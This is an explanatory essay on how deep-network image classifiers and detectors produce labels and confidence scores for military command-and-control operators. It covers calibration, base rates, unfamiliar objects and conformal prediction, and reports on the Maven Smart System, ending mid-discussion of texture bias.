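# What operators need to understand about deep network classifiers in command and control

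## The classifier and its operator in command and control

Armed forces use computer programs to find and label objects in images from satellites, drones and ships' cameras, and people then act on the labels. Many of these programs are deep networks, which are models made of many layers of simple numerical units whose connection strengths are set by training on examples. For instance, a ship's automated threat detection system might detect a small object on the horizon and draw a box around it on a bridge officer's screen, labeled "fast attack craft" (a small, quick warship that carries guns, missiles or torpedoes). The officer can warn the captain, turn the ship, point another sensor at the object, or treat the box as a mistake.

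*AI Researcher Offers Insight on Promise, Pitfalls of Machine Learning* (Chen, 2019) reports a scenario from Ranjeev Mittu, who headed a branch of the US Naval Research Laboratory that works on decision systems. In it, an officer knows that a handful of uncertain pixels can mislead the network and must decide whether to believe it. Mittu's answer was that a human will have to examine the object further. He left open what the human should look at and how much they must understand about the network to examine the object well.

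### Labels, operators and reliance

Command and control means the people, procedures and systems through which a commander directs forces. Much of the work consists of judging what is where and passing those judgements from one person to the next. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed an AI targeting tool. In the corps' exercises, soldiers usually found possible targets, identified and located them, filtered them down to the lawful and valid ones, ranked them, assigned them to firing units and fired, in that order. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as part of an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. It is used at the start of this process, and the people who handle the later steps receive its label, often without the image it came from.

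The operator is the person who sees the classifier's output and accepts it, rejects it or passes it on. One label can have several operators, such as an image analyst, then the officer who chooses among targets, then the commander who approves a strike.

*Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Air Force by the research institute RAND, lists faster decisions, more capacity for large and mixed streams of data, and better use of people among the possible gains from machine learning. Each of these gains depends on military staff acting on the machine's output, at least some of the time, without redoing its work.

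Reliance means acting on a system's output, while trust is an attitude towards the system, and an operator can have one without the other. An officer who distrusts the detector may still turn the ship because there is no time to check, and a colleague who trusts it may still check with binoculars. Blind trust means accepting outputs without regard to whether they are likely to be right in the case at hand. Frequent acceptance alone does not prove blind trust. If a classifier gets 99 labels in 100 right in clear weather, it is sensible for an operator to accept nearly all of them. It is not sensible to accept labels at the same rate in fog if the classifier gets only 60 in 100 right there.

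In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first, was persuaded, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up on his screen. The clicking could have been justified if the system was good enough. A commander should worry more that, by Manson's account, the targeter could see little of why the machine had flagged each object, and so had little basis for telling a probable error from a probable hit.

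### From pixels to a box on the screen

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has a value for red, green and blue at each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies some of these numbers by its own weights (the connection strengths), adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, commonly "if negative, output zero". The next layer does the same to the outputs of the first, and so on through dozens of layers.

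Mittu described the layers to Chen using a picture of a dog. The lowest layers process primitive details such as pixel values, the next process edges, and higher ones process combinations of edges, such as a nose. For a boat, one might expect edges, then a bow or a mast. This is a fair first sketch, but engineers do not assign these roles. Training sets the weights, and a unit need not match any part of a boat that a sailor could name.

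Two designs dominate. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the whole image. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values by the filter's weights and adds the results to measure how strongly that patch matches the filter. For example, a filter might have three rows, each with the weights −1, 0 and 1. Its output is 0 over even grey sea, where every pixel has brightness 0.2, because the weighted values cancel. At the side of a pale hull, where the pixels in each row have brightness 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, each row gives 0.7 and the output is 2.1, so the filter detects vertical edges. Later filters work on the outputs of earlier ones, so they take in increasingly large areas of the image.

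A vision transformer instead cuts an image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, which gives 196 patches for the image above. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. Each layer then updates every patch's list with a weighted mix of the lists from all the others, using weights computed from the lists themselves. Even the first layer can therefore combine information from a patch of hull and a patch of wake at the far edge of the frame, whereas a convolutional network would need several layers to do so.

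Each layer outputs a representation, a list of numbers that encodes the input. In both designs, the label depends only on the final representation, here called z, which typically has several hundred to a few thousand entries. Two images that produce the same z therefore receive the same label, however different they look to a person.

The network turns z into one score per class with a single step of arithmetic, Wz + b. W is a table of weights with a row for each class, and b is a list with one fixed number per class. Suppose, to keep the sums short, that z has only two entries, 3 and 1, and that the classes are fast attack craft, fishing boat and patrol vessel:

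| Class | Row of W | Entry of b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast attack craft | 1, 1 | 0 | 1×3 + 1×1 + 0 = 4 |
| Fishing boat | 0, 1 | 1 | 0×3 + 1×1 + 1 = 2 |
| Patrol vessel | 1, −2 | 0 | 1×3 − 2×1 + 0 = 1 |

Scores of 4, 2 and 1 have no natural unit, so most classifiers convert them with a function called softmax. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

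$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here the three powers are about 54.6, 7.39 and 2.72, and their total is 64.7. Dividing each by the total gives 0.84 for fast attack craft, 0.11 for fishing boat and 0.04 for patrol vessel, which sum to one apart from rounding. The largest, 0.84, is the confidence score, the number between 0 and 1 that the classifier attaches to its label. The formula does not guarantee that 84 in 100 labels with this score are correct, even though the score looks like a probability. That depends on how well the classifier is calibrated.

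The formula guarantees that the numbers sum to one for any object. Suppose a navigation buoy is in front of the camera and the list has no class for buoys. The network still computes a z and three scores, and it has no way to answer "none of these". If the scores are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, softmax returns 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28, and an alert operator might guess from the even spread that something is off. But if the scores are −4, −6 and −7, softmax returns 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, exactly the figures for the first boat, because only the differences between scores affect the result. The operator then sees a confident label even though the raw evidence for every class is poor.

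As a partial remedy, engineers can add a class for "something else", but the network has to learn it from examples, and no set of examples covers every floating object. They can also convert each score separately with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s), which turns a score of 4 into 0.98 and a score of −4 into 0.02. The results do not have to sum to one, so all classes can come out low. However, an unfamiliar object may still produce a high raw score.

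A classifier assigns one label to a whole picture. The officer's screen showed a box, which requires a detector that also finds where the objects are. A typical detector considers many candidate regions at once. For each region, it computes class scores and four numbers that set the position and size of a box. Several candidates usually land on the same boat, so the detector then removes duplicates. It divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover, and if the ratio exceeds a set limit, it keeps only the box with the higher score. For example, two boxes of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels cover 120 in total, a ratio of 0.67, so with a limit of 0.5 the detector removes the lower-scoring box. When two real boats are moored side by side, this step can remove the box around one of them.

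The last step is to apply a threshold, a confidence score below which the system shows nothing. The designers, or sometimes the users, choose it. With a threshold of 0.5, the score of 0.84 passes, and the officer sees a box and the words "fast attack craft". The officer usually doesn't see the 0.11 for fishing boat or any of the arithmetic behind the scores.

### What training rewards

Training sets the classifier's weights, starting from random values and using a large set of images that people have already labeled. For the Pentagon's Project Maven, the set held at least 4 million images of military objects such as warships, according to the *Project Maven* article on Kris Yotam's wiki. That article is a copy of a Wikipedia article, so it is a weak source for the number, but the order of magnitude is plausible.

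Training repeats one cycle many times. The network processes a batch of images, and a formula called the loss measures how badly it did. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence the network gave to the correct label. If the boat in the example is a fast attack craft, the network gave the correct label a confidence of 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If it is a fishing boat, the correct label got only 0.11, and the loss is 2.17. The training program then works backwards through the layers, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

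The loss falls whenever the network uses a pattern that predicts the label in the training images, even one that a person would not use or could not see. Nothing in the training cycle refers to hulls, weapons or intent. Suppose that most of the training photographs of fast attack craft show them at speed, with a broad white wake, and most of the fishing boats are at anchor. A network that responds to wakes will do very well on those photographs but badly on a fishing boat running for harbour ahead of a storm, or an attack craft drifting with its engines off. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a cue like this, which predicts the class in the training data but fails elsewhere. Other patterns, such as a fine texture a few pixels across, may remain reliable at sea and still mean nothing to a human observer. An operator who asks "what would make me call this an attack craft?" may therefore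 be considering cues that played no part in the label.

Because a classifier depends on its training images, it can also get worse without anyone changing it. Soldiers whom Probasco's team interviewed recalled that an algorithm still worked but performed less well as the weather changed. They went back to the developers, who improved it across different conditions. The change in weather had caused distribution shift, a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it meets in use. Walsh and colleagues describe a related measure for military problems in general, the "rate of environment change", which is how long it takes for conditions to change so much that past tactics and learning are out of date. They give the example of an environment in which knowledge stays valid for at least two weeks but probably not for more than a month. In the weather case, few units could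 have counted on both of the things that helped, which were users who noticed the decline and developers at hand who revised the algorithm on a 90-day cycle.

Deliberate interference is another danger. In 2019, Mittu gave the example of a network trained on millions of dog pictures that may classify a dog as a rabbit if someone alters a few pixels in the image. He added that building such networks involves a good deal of art, and that there were very few scientific methods for telling when they would fail. Research has grown since then, but an operator still cannot tell from the label how the network is likely to fail.

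### False positives and false negatives

A classifier can make two kinds of error for any class. A false positive occurs when it gives the class label to an object that does not belong to the class, such as when it labels a fishing boat "fast attack craft". A false negative occurs when it misses an object that does belong, either by giving it another label or by showing no box at all. The mislabelled fishing boat is therefore a false positive for "fast attack craft" and also a false negative for "fishing boat", and which of these errors does harm depends on the mission.

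Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases the risk of missing real targets. Suppose three real attack craft receive scores of 0.95, 0.84 and 0.60 for that class, and a fishing boat receives 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the system marks all four as attack craft. With a threshold of 0.8, it no longer marks the fishing boat, but it also misses the third attack craft. No threshold gets all four right, because the fishing boat scores higher than one of the attack craft. Mittu described this problem to Chen, saying that it is sometimes very hard to raise accuracy while keeping the false alarm rate low.

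A human check protects better against false positives than against missed craft. A false positive appears on the screen, where an operator can at least look at it and reject it. Because a missed craft is not marked, finding it means searching the imagery in which the system detected nothing, which is the labour the system was bought to save.

### The Maven Smart System

Most American operators now see labels of this kind through the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, distinguishes this system from Maven itself, which news reports tend to treat as the same thing. Maven is a Pentagon programme with many parts, including automatic target recognition software, which finds and labels objects. The Maven Smart System is the platform that displays those labels together with much other data. Palantir is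 its main software contractor.

Project Maven began in April 2017, according to *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with Manson about her book on the programme. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set it up by memo, and Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran it. Its first task was drone video. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, told Congress in May 2026 that analysts at the time spent sixteen-hour days watching video feeds for small anomalies. The engineers thought models could sift the feeds and alert an analyst when an object of interest appeared (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took charge of the image side in January 2023, according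 to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

Computer-vision models mark possible targets in live satellite or drone video with a yellow box. According to the wiki, blue boxes mark friendly forces and places on the no-strike list. *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026), an army news story, calls the system a "digital spotter" and describes a shared map that shows commanders friendly forces and threats. The map draws on many sources besides images. CSIS cites Manson's count of 179 data sources at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, in 2024.

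The platform lets users act on detections as well as view them. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, a user selects a detected target, compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result, all in one interface. Stanley has said that this previously took eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Users also validate the labels, and Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. Merging the steps still changes the operator's position, because each manual transfer of a label between systems gave someone a chance to check it again, whether or not anyone did.

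Language models, programs trained on text that answer questions in ordinary language, came later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model, Claude, to classified networks. A former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA told Manson that such models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and draft courses of action. They can also take in thousands of detections from the vision models and look for patterns over time. In that second use, the language model works from the vision model's labels, so a mislabeled boat can end up in a written assessment, separate from the image that would expose the error. After a dispute over limits on military use, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Maven Smart System*, running coverage by the trade outlet DefenseScoop, reports that the department is poised to move all classified AI work off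 Anthropic by October 2026.

Use of the platform has spread fast, though the reported user counts don't all agree. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) describes a five-year contract meant to bring it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run American operations by region or function. In 2025 the NGA's director reported over 20,000 active users, four times as many as in March 2024 (MeriTalk, *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*). That implies about 5,000 users in March 2024, yet Palantir's chief technology officer, asking Congress for more money that year, spoke of "tens of thousands". Stanley's figure for May 2026 is over 50,000. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months, so the official number is more reliable.

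Part of the disagreement may come from what people count as a user. Hvylya's *130 Sites, 1 Billion Detections*, a second-hand summary of an extract from Manson's book, reports that an admiral at Central Command described 13,000 accounts there and 2,500 people who log in at least a few times a week. It also reports that the NGA had stored one billion machine detections by mid-2025. A workforce of that size could have examined only a small part of them.

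By the autumn of 2026, every combatant command used Maven, and commanders who once waited hours for new satellite imagery received it within minutes with target detections already marked, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened access to all its commands, including reserves, on 1 October, and that some 5,500 Marines had used the system in the month before an August training summit. A March 2026 memo ordered that Maven become a program of record, which means a permanent line in the defence budget, by the end of September. But unnamed sources in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) said that the Pentagon had disclosed little about progress beyond fragmented deployments. A Pentagon official did not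 answer directly when DefenseScoop asked whether every command could access the newest functions.

The daily target volumes in circulation come mostly from the American war with Iran, Operation Epic Fury, and they measure different things.

| Figure | Who gave it | Where it appears | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | US Central Command | Hendrix | Targets struck; the command spoke of AI tools but did not name Maven |
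| More than 2,000 targets in 96 hours | Pentagon officials | Terrill | Targets identified and bombed with the use of Maven |
| Upwards of 13,000 targets by mid-May 2026 | The Pentagon's AI chief | Stanley | Targets struck with help from Maven and a second data platform |
| About 1,000 a day before language models, 5,000 a day with them | Manson, a reporter | GZERO Media | Targets the system could process |

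Manson's own reporting links the first of these figures to Maven, though she cautions that AI may not account for a thousand targets in a day. Her figure of 5,000 targets a day is a capacity. The officials' figure of 2,000 strikes in four days averages about 500 a day, a tenth of that capacity. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* presents the capacity as the number of targets hit, which the official totals do not support. CSIS reports an unnamed NGA official's estimate that computer vision made targeting ten times as fast and language models a further five times. Applied to the roughly 100 targets a day that Hvylya gives for the period before Maven, those factors yield 1,000 and then 5,000. These figures therefore look more like one agency's estimate, repeated in several places, than independent measurements.

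The time available per label matters most to the operator. Probasco found that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the efficiency of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it doesn't measure how many labels were right. CSIS says faster decisions need not reduce rigour or judgement, but it gives no error rate to support this either. Army leaders want to go further and make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the decisions equally and each decision needed only one person, they would have 72 seconds for each, enough to look at the picture, the label and, where the interface shows one, the confidence score.

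## What a confidence score tells an operator

An operator with about a minute for each label is likely to rely on the confidence score and read "92% tank" as a 92% chance that the object is a tank, which can be badly wrong. *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, a War on the Rocks article by the military pilot Daniel Eichler and the data engineer Ronald Thompson, imagines a soldier whose small drone reports three men a kilometre away and gives them a 59% chance of being hostile. Eichler and Thompson argue that one soldier would treat the figure as a coin toss and another as a near certainty. They want soldiers to learn enough probability to see that 41 such groups in 100 would not be hostile. This is good advice, but it assumes that about 59 in 100 groups with that score are hostile. If only 35 were, a soldier who understood probability perfectly would still overestimate the danger.

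### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence scores and the share of labels that prove right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8. If the network is calibrated, about 80 of them are correct. They define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

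where Ŷ is the network's label, Y is the true class and P̂ is the confidence score. In words, among all the labels with score p, a share p are right.

Nobody can check this for every possible score with a finite number of images, so engineers sort labels into bins, such as all those with scores between 0.9 and 1. For each bin, they compare the average score with the share of correct labels. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of labels in each bin:

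$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the total number of labels, |B_m| is the number in bin m, acc is the share of those labels that are right, and conf is their average score. Suppose a test has 300 labels. The top bin has 200 labels with an average score of 0.95, and 160 of them are right, so the gap is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. The other 100 are in a lower bin with an average score of 0.65, and 60 of them are right, so the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 2/3 × 0.15 + 1/3 × 0.05, or about 0.12. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest also looking at the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 here.

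A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a program that ignores its input and always returns the overall frequency of each class can be perfectly calibrated. An average can also hide differences that matter in the field. Suppose a classifier gives 100 "tank" labels a score of 0.92, half of them on open ground and half in woodland. If 49 of the 50 labels on open ground are right and 43 of the 50 in woodland are right, the total is 92 and the calibration looks perfect, but an operator watching the woodland should expect about one label in seven to be wrong.

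Operators cannot judge calibration from a few cases. Even if labels scored 0.92 are correct exactly 92% of the time, a set of ten will include two or more errors about 19% of the time. A unit would need to verify about a hundred labels with similar scores to distinguish 92% accuracy from 80% with reasonable assurance.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the newer networks of their time were much more accurate than older ones but tended to be overconfident. This may be because a network that already labels nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. Raising the confidence in a correct label from 0.84 to 0.99 cuts the loss on that image from 0.17 to 0.01. In one of their training runs, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images rose, because the network's labels were improving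 but its probabilities were getting worse. Deeper and wider networks were more poorly calibrated in their experiments, though they did not claim to have shown the cause.

The remedy they recommended is temperature scaling, in which engineers divide all the raw scores by a single number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 2, the scores of 4, 2 and 1 for the boat on the horizon become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidences change from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. A temperature above 1 spreads the confidence more evenly, and one below 1 concentrates it. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labeled images they kept out of training. The network's weights stay the same, and so does the label it assigns, because dividing every score by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest.

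| Test data | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| Photographs of 200 bird species | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Reuters news articles, 8 topics | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Guo and colleagues obtained these results for one network on each dataset. The news classifier was already well calibrated, so it had little room to improve. Researchers still study the method, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) is about its elementary properties.

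Rescaling never changes a label, but it can change what an operator sees. If the display hides everything below 0.8, the boat is visible at its original score of 0.84 but hidden once rescaling lowers the score to 0.63. Anyone who changes the temperature therefore has to reconsider the threshold too. A single temperature cannot fix the woodland problem, because it also lowers the scores on open ground, where they may already be too low.

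### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose a drone films 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. A detector finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles. It raises 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so 31% of its alarms are correct. Most of the alarms are false despite the detector's low error rates, because the other vehicles are so numerous that even 2% of them outnumber the launchers.

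A much larger share of the same detector's alarms would be correct in a place with more launchers. If 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, it would raise 900 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so 83% of its alarms would be correct. An operator who learned to trust its alarms there and then moved to the first area would be relying on a figure that no longer applied, even though the software had not changed.

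A confidence score can mislead when targets are rarer in the field than in the images used to train and calibrate the network. This is common, because engineers include many examples of a rare target so that the network can learn to recognize it. Suppose half the images show launchers and half show other vehicles. Among the images that score 0.92, there are 92 launchers for every 8 other vehicles, or odds of 11.5 to 1. If the field has 1 launcher for every 99 other vehicles, the odds at that score are 99 times lower, or 0.116 to 1, and the chance that the vehicle is a launcher is about 10%. This calculation optimistically assumes that launchers and other vehicles look the same in the field as in the calibration images.

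Engineers can build the correction into the display if they know how common launchers are. In war, they often have only an estimate. If 1 vehicle in 20 is a launcher, the corrected figure is 38% instead of 10%, so the display might have to show a range.

A 31% chance can still be useful. The detector has narrowed 10,000 vehicles to 288, including 90 of the 100 launchers. That is a good reason to send another sensor, but not a good reason to fire. If a second detector has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it will flag 81 of the 90 launchers and only about 4 of the 198 other vehicles, so 95% of the vehicles that both detectors flag will be launchers. But two networks trained on similar photographs may both mistake the same pipe-carrying lorry for a launcher. A different kind of source is better if the enemy does not control it. Ranjeev Mittu of the Naval Research Laboratory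 warned Chen, for instance, that ships can fake the position and other details they broadcast.

### Calibration when conditions change

Guo and colleagues assumed that the images engineers use to set the temperature come from the same distribution as the images the network classifies in use. Ovadia and colleagues tested cases where the distributions differ. They trained networks on ordinary pictures, then distorted the test pictures in 16 ways, including blur, at five levels of intensity each. For each distorted set, they measured the accuracy and calibration of a plain network, a temperature-scaled one and several alternatives.

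One alternative averages the confidences of an ensemble, here ten networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Another, dropout, runs the image through the network many times, switching off a different random selection of units each time, and averages the results. The ECE values below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. A quarter of the distorted sets had an ECE at or above the figure in the last column.

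| Method | Median ECE | Upper-quartile ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling helped, but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.18 means that scores and accuracy still differed by 18 percentage points on average. Guo and colleagues had brought the ECE below 0.01 on undistorted CIFAR-10 pictures with their own, mostly larger networks. In another test, Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of the input values in data about clicks on advertisements. Temperature scaling made calibration worse in that test, with a median ECE of 0.113, compared with 0.097 without it.

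Suppose engineers choose the temperature using clear images, so that labels with a score of 0.92 are right 92% of the time. In fog, the network makes more mistakes, but the differences between its raw scores may not shrink enough to lower its confidence to match. It may still give scores of 0.92 to labels that are right only 70% of the time, which misleads the operator in conditions where an accurate score would be most useful.

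With enough labeled images from the new conditions, engineers can measure the gap and choose a new temperature. But labeling the images takes time, and weather can change much faster than the 90-day cycle on which developers revised the algorithm for the 18th Airborne Corps. Engineers can build an ensemble without knowing the change in advance, and Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit of larger groups. However, five networks need about five times the computing for each image, which is a serious burden on a small drone. The networks in these experiments are old, so their error rates don't indicate how often a current military detector would err. The experiments still show that good calibration on familiar images is weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones.

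### Objects unlike any in the training set

An object with no correct label on the network's list is a harder case than a distorted tank, which still has one. For example, a network whose three classes are all vessels must label a navigation buoy as some kind of vessel. The way the confidence score is calculated does not guarantee a low score for an unfamiliar object.

The attack craft's final representation, z, was (3, 1), which gave scores of 4, 2 and 1. If a strange object produces a z of (6, 2), twice as large in the same proportions, the same weights give it scores of 8, 3 and 2, and a confidence of 0.99 that it is a fast attack craft. The object is further from anything in training than the real boat is, but its confidence score is higher. Training does not correct this, because the loss depends only on the training images and none of them lies in that region.

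Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, then showed them images from an entirely different set. Most methods gave high confidence. They also trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from genetic sequences, then tested them with sequences from 60 other classes mixed in. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right.

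The cheapest way to flag unfamiliar inputs is to reject any label with a low confidence score. A refinement uses entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its confidence over the classes:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For three classes, the entropy H ranges from 0, when one class has all the confidence, to 1.10, when each has a third. The attack craft, with confidences of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, has an entropy of 0.52. A buoy with confidences of 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28 has an entropy of 1.08, so a limit of 0.9 would flag it. A buoy with raw scores of −4, −6 and −7 would not be flagged, because its confidences would be the same as the attack craft's. Both methods work only when the network spreads its confidence across the classes.

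An ensemble adds a check for disagreement. If one network gives "tank" a score of 95% and another gives "lorry" 95%, their average is close to an even split, which warns the operator of a doubt that neither score would show alone. Mittu thought that combining different AI techniques could similarly make a system more robust to poor data. But networks trained on the same images can learn the same shortcut. If they all respond to a wake, they will agree about any object that trails one, even when they are wrong.

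Other methods measure how far an object's representation lies from those of the training images, and flag the object if the distance is too great. They fail when the network has discarded whatever makes the object different. A wooden decoy and a real launcher may have nearly the same representation, because nothing in training required the network to separate them. Engineers can also train a detector on known examples of irrelevant objects, but its success on those examples does not show that it will catch new ones. *Trust Issues* (2020) found a similar problem in tables of medical data, where uncertainty estimates did not reliably detect unfamiliar cases.

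Flagging also has a base-rate problem. Suppose 10 objects in 1,000 are unfamiliar, and a method catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will produce about 50 false warnings, and an operator who checks every warning will find an ordinary object about five times in six.

Specialists in combat identification, the task of working out who or what an object on the battlefield is, treat the list of classes itself as uncertain. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) names four difficulties in combining reports from different sensors: the evidence may be imprecise, it may be unclear which object it concerns, sources may conflict, and the true identity may not be on the list. Softmax has to divide all its support among the named classes, whereas a transferable belief model can assign support to a group of possibilities, such as "fishing boat or patrol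 vessel", without dividing it between them, and can hold some back for "none of these".

### Several possible labels

Conformal prediction also gives the operator a set of labels, but it starts from an ordinary classifier and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Engineers choose a coverage, say 90%, meaning that the set should contain the true label at least 90% of the time. They then collect labeled images not used in training and, for each one, subtract the network's confidence in the correct class from 1. The result is large when that confidence was low.

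They sort the results from 99 such images from smallest to largest and take the 90th. The general rule for n images and a permitted miss rate α is to take result number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If the 90th result is 0.80, the program lists every class with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 for each new image. The first boat, with confidences of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, gets the single label "fast attack craft". Another boat, with 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, gets "fast attack craft or fishing boat", so the officer knows which two types to tell apart through binoculars.

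The guarantee depends on the new image and the 99 earlier ones coming from the same source, with their order irrelevant. The new image is then equally likely to hold any of the 100 places when the images are ranked from the highest score the network gave the true label to the lowest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, and in those cases the set contains its true label. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor network produces longer sets.

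The 90% coverage figure is valid only if the new image could have been one of the earlier ones, a condition called exchangeability. Fog, a new camera or a change in enemy camouflage can violate this condition, and the program will still print "90% coverage". A buoy also violates it, because no vessel label is correct for a buoy. The buoy with confidences of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 gets the single label "fast attack craft", just as the real boat did.

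Coverage is also an average over all images. If 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher, a program could leave "launcher" off its list of possible labels for every launcher and still achieve 99% coverage by including the correct label for every other vehicle. Engineers can prevent this by applying the procedure to each class separately. This requires at least 9 labeled images of each class for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage, which may be hard to find for a rare weapon.

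Even if a classifier's label sets contain the correct label 90% of the time overall, its short sets can be right less often. Suppose the classifier gives several labels for each of 400 images in 1,000, and these sets always contain the correct label. It gives one label for each of the other 600 images, and 500 of those labels are right. Overall coverage is 90%, but a single label is right only 83% of the time, so an operator who sees one label and assumes a 90% chance is overestimating.

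### Telling people how reliable an aid is

Even a correct confidence score helps only if operators rely on the aid more when it is more likely to be right than they are. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* describes an experiment in which 91 college students looked at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They worked with no aid or with one that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The students relied on the aid too much (misuse, at a rate of 0.27) more often than too little (disuse, at 0.13), and this held at every level of reliability.

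Some of this imbalance could be sensible, even though it sounds like blind trust. A student who always followed the 90% aid would accept all of its bad advice and never reject its good advice, so every error would count as misuse. That student would still be right 90% of the time, perhaps more often than without the aid. Always following the 60% aid is much harder to defend, so the imbalance there is more worrying.

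In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), 41 participants searched for targets with help from an imperfect aid, which was either an "expert" or a "novice" and gave its advice with 75%, 50% or 25% confidence. Participants complied more readily with the highly confident expert. People therefore respond to a confidence figure, at least when it comes with a claim to expertise. This supports showing operators only calibrated scores, since an inflated score is likely to make them comply with advice more than its accuracy justifies.

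*Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* reports an experiment in which 28 soldiers detected and identified simulated people in a virtual environment, in daylight and at night, with and without a system that highlighted targets. The system was more likely to detect one identity than another, so a highlight was a clue to the person's identity. Justin Hollands, a researcher at Canada's defence research agency, told Motherboard in *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* that participants who knew about such a bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. Highlighting greatly improved detection whichever identity the system detected more often.

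Whether the informed participants relied on the system more appropriately depends on how much they changed their judgments. Suppose a system highlights 90% of enemies and 60% of friendly soldiers, and there are 100 of each. It highlights 150 people, of whom 90 are enemies, so a highlight should raise a soldier's estimate that someone is an enemy from 50% to 60%. A soldier who knows the bias but still treats every highlighted person as an enemy will be wrong about 60 friendly soldiers. At night, the highlight may be almost all the evidence the soldier has. In daylight, if the soldier's own view makes a friend ten times as likely as an enemy, the highlight should reduce those odds only to about seven to one.

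## Which visual cues networks use and which people use

An operator who checks a label by looking at the image relies mainly on the object's outline and the arrangement of its parts. The network may have based the label on something else in the image, such as a surface pattern or the ground around the object.

### Texture and shape

If a photograph of a cat is altered so that the cat keeps its outline but has elephant skin instead of fur, people still call it a cat. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a standard convolutional network (CNN) labeled such a picture "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence.

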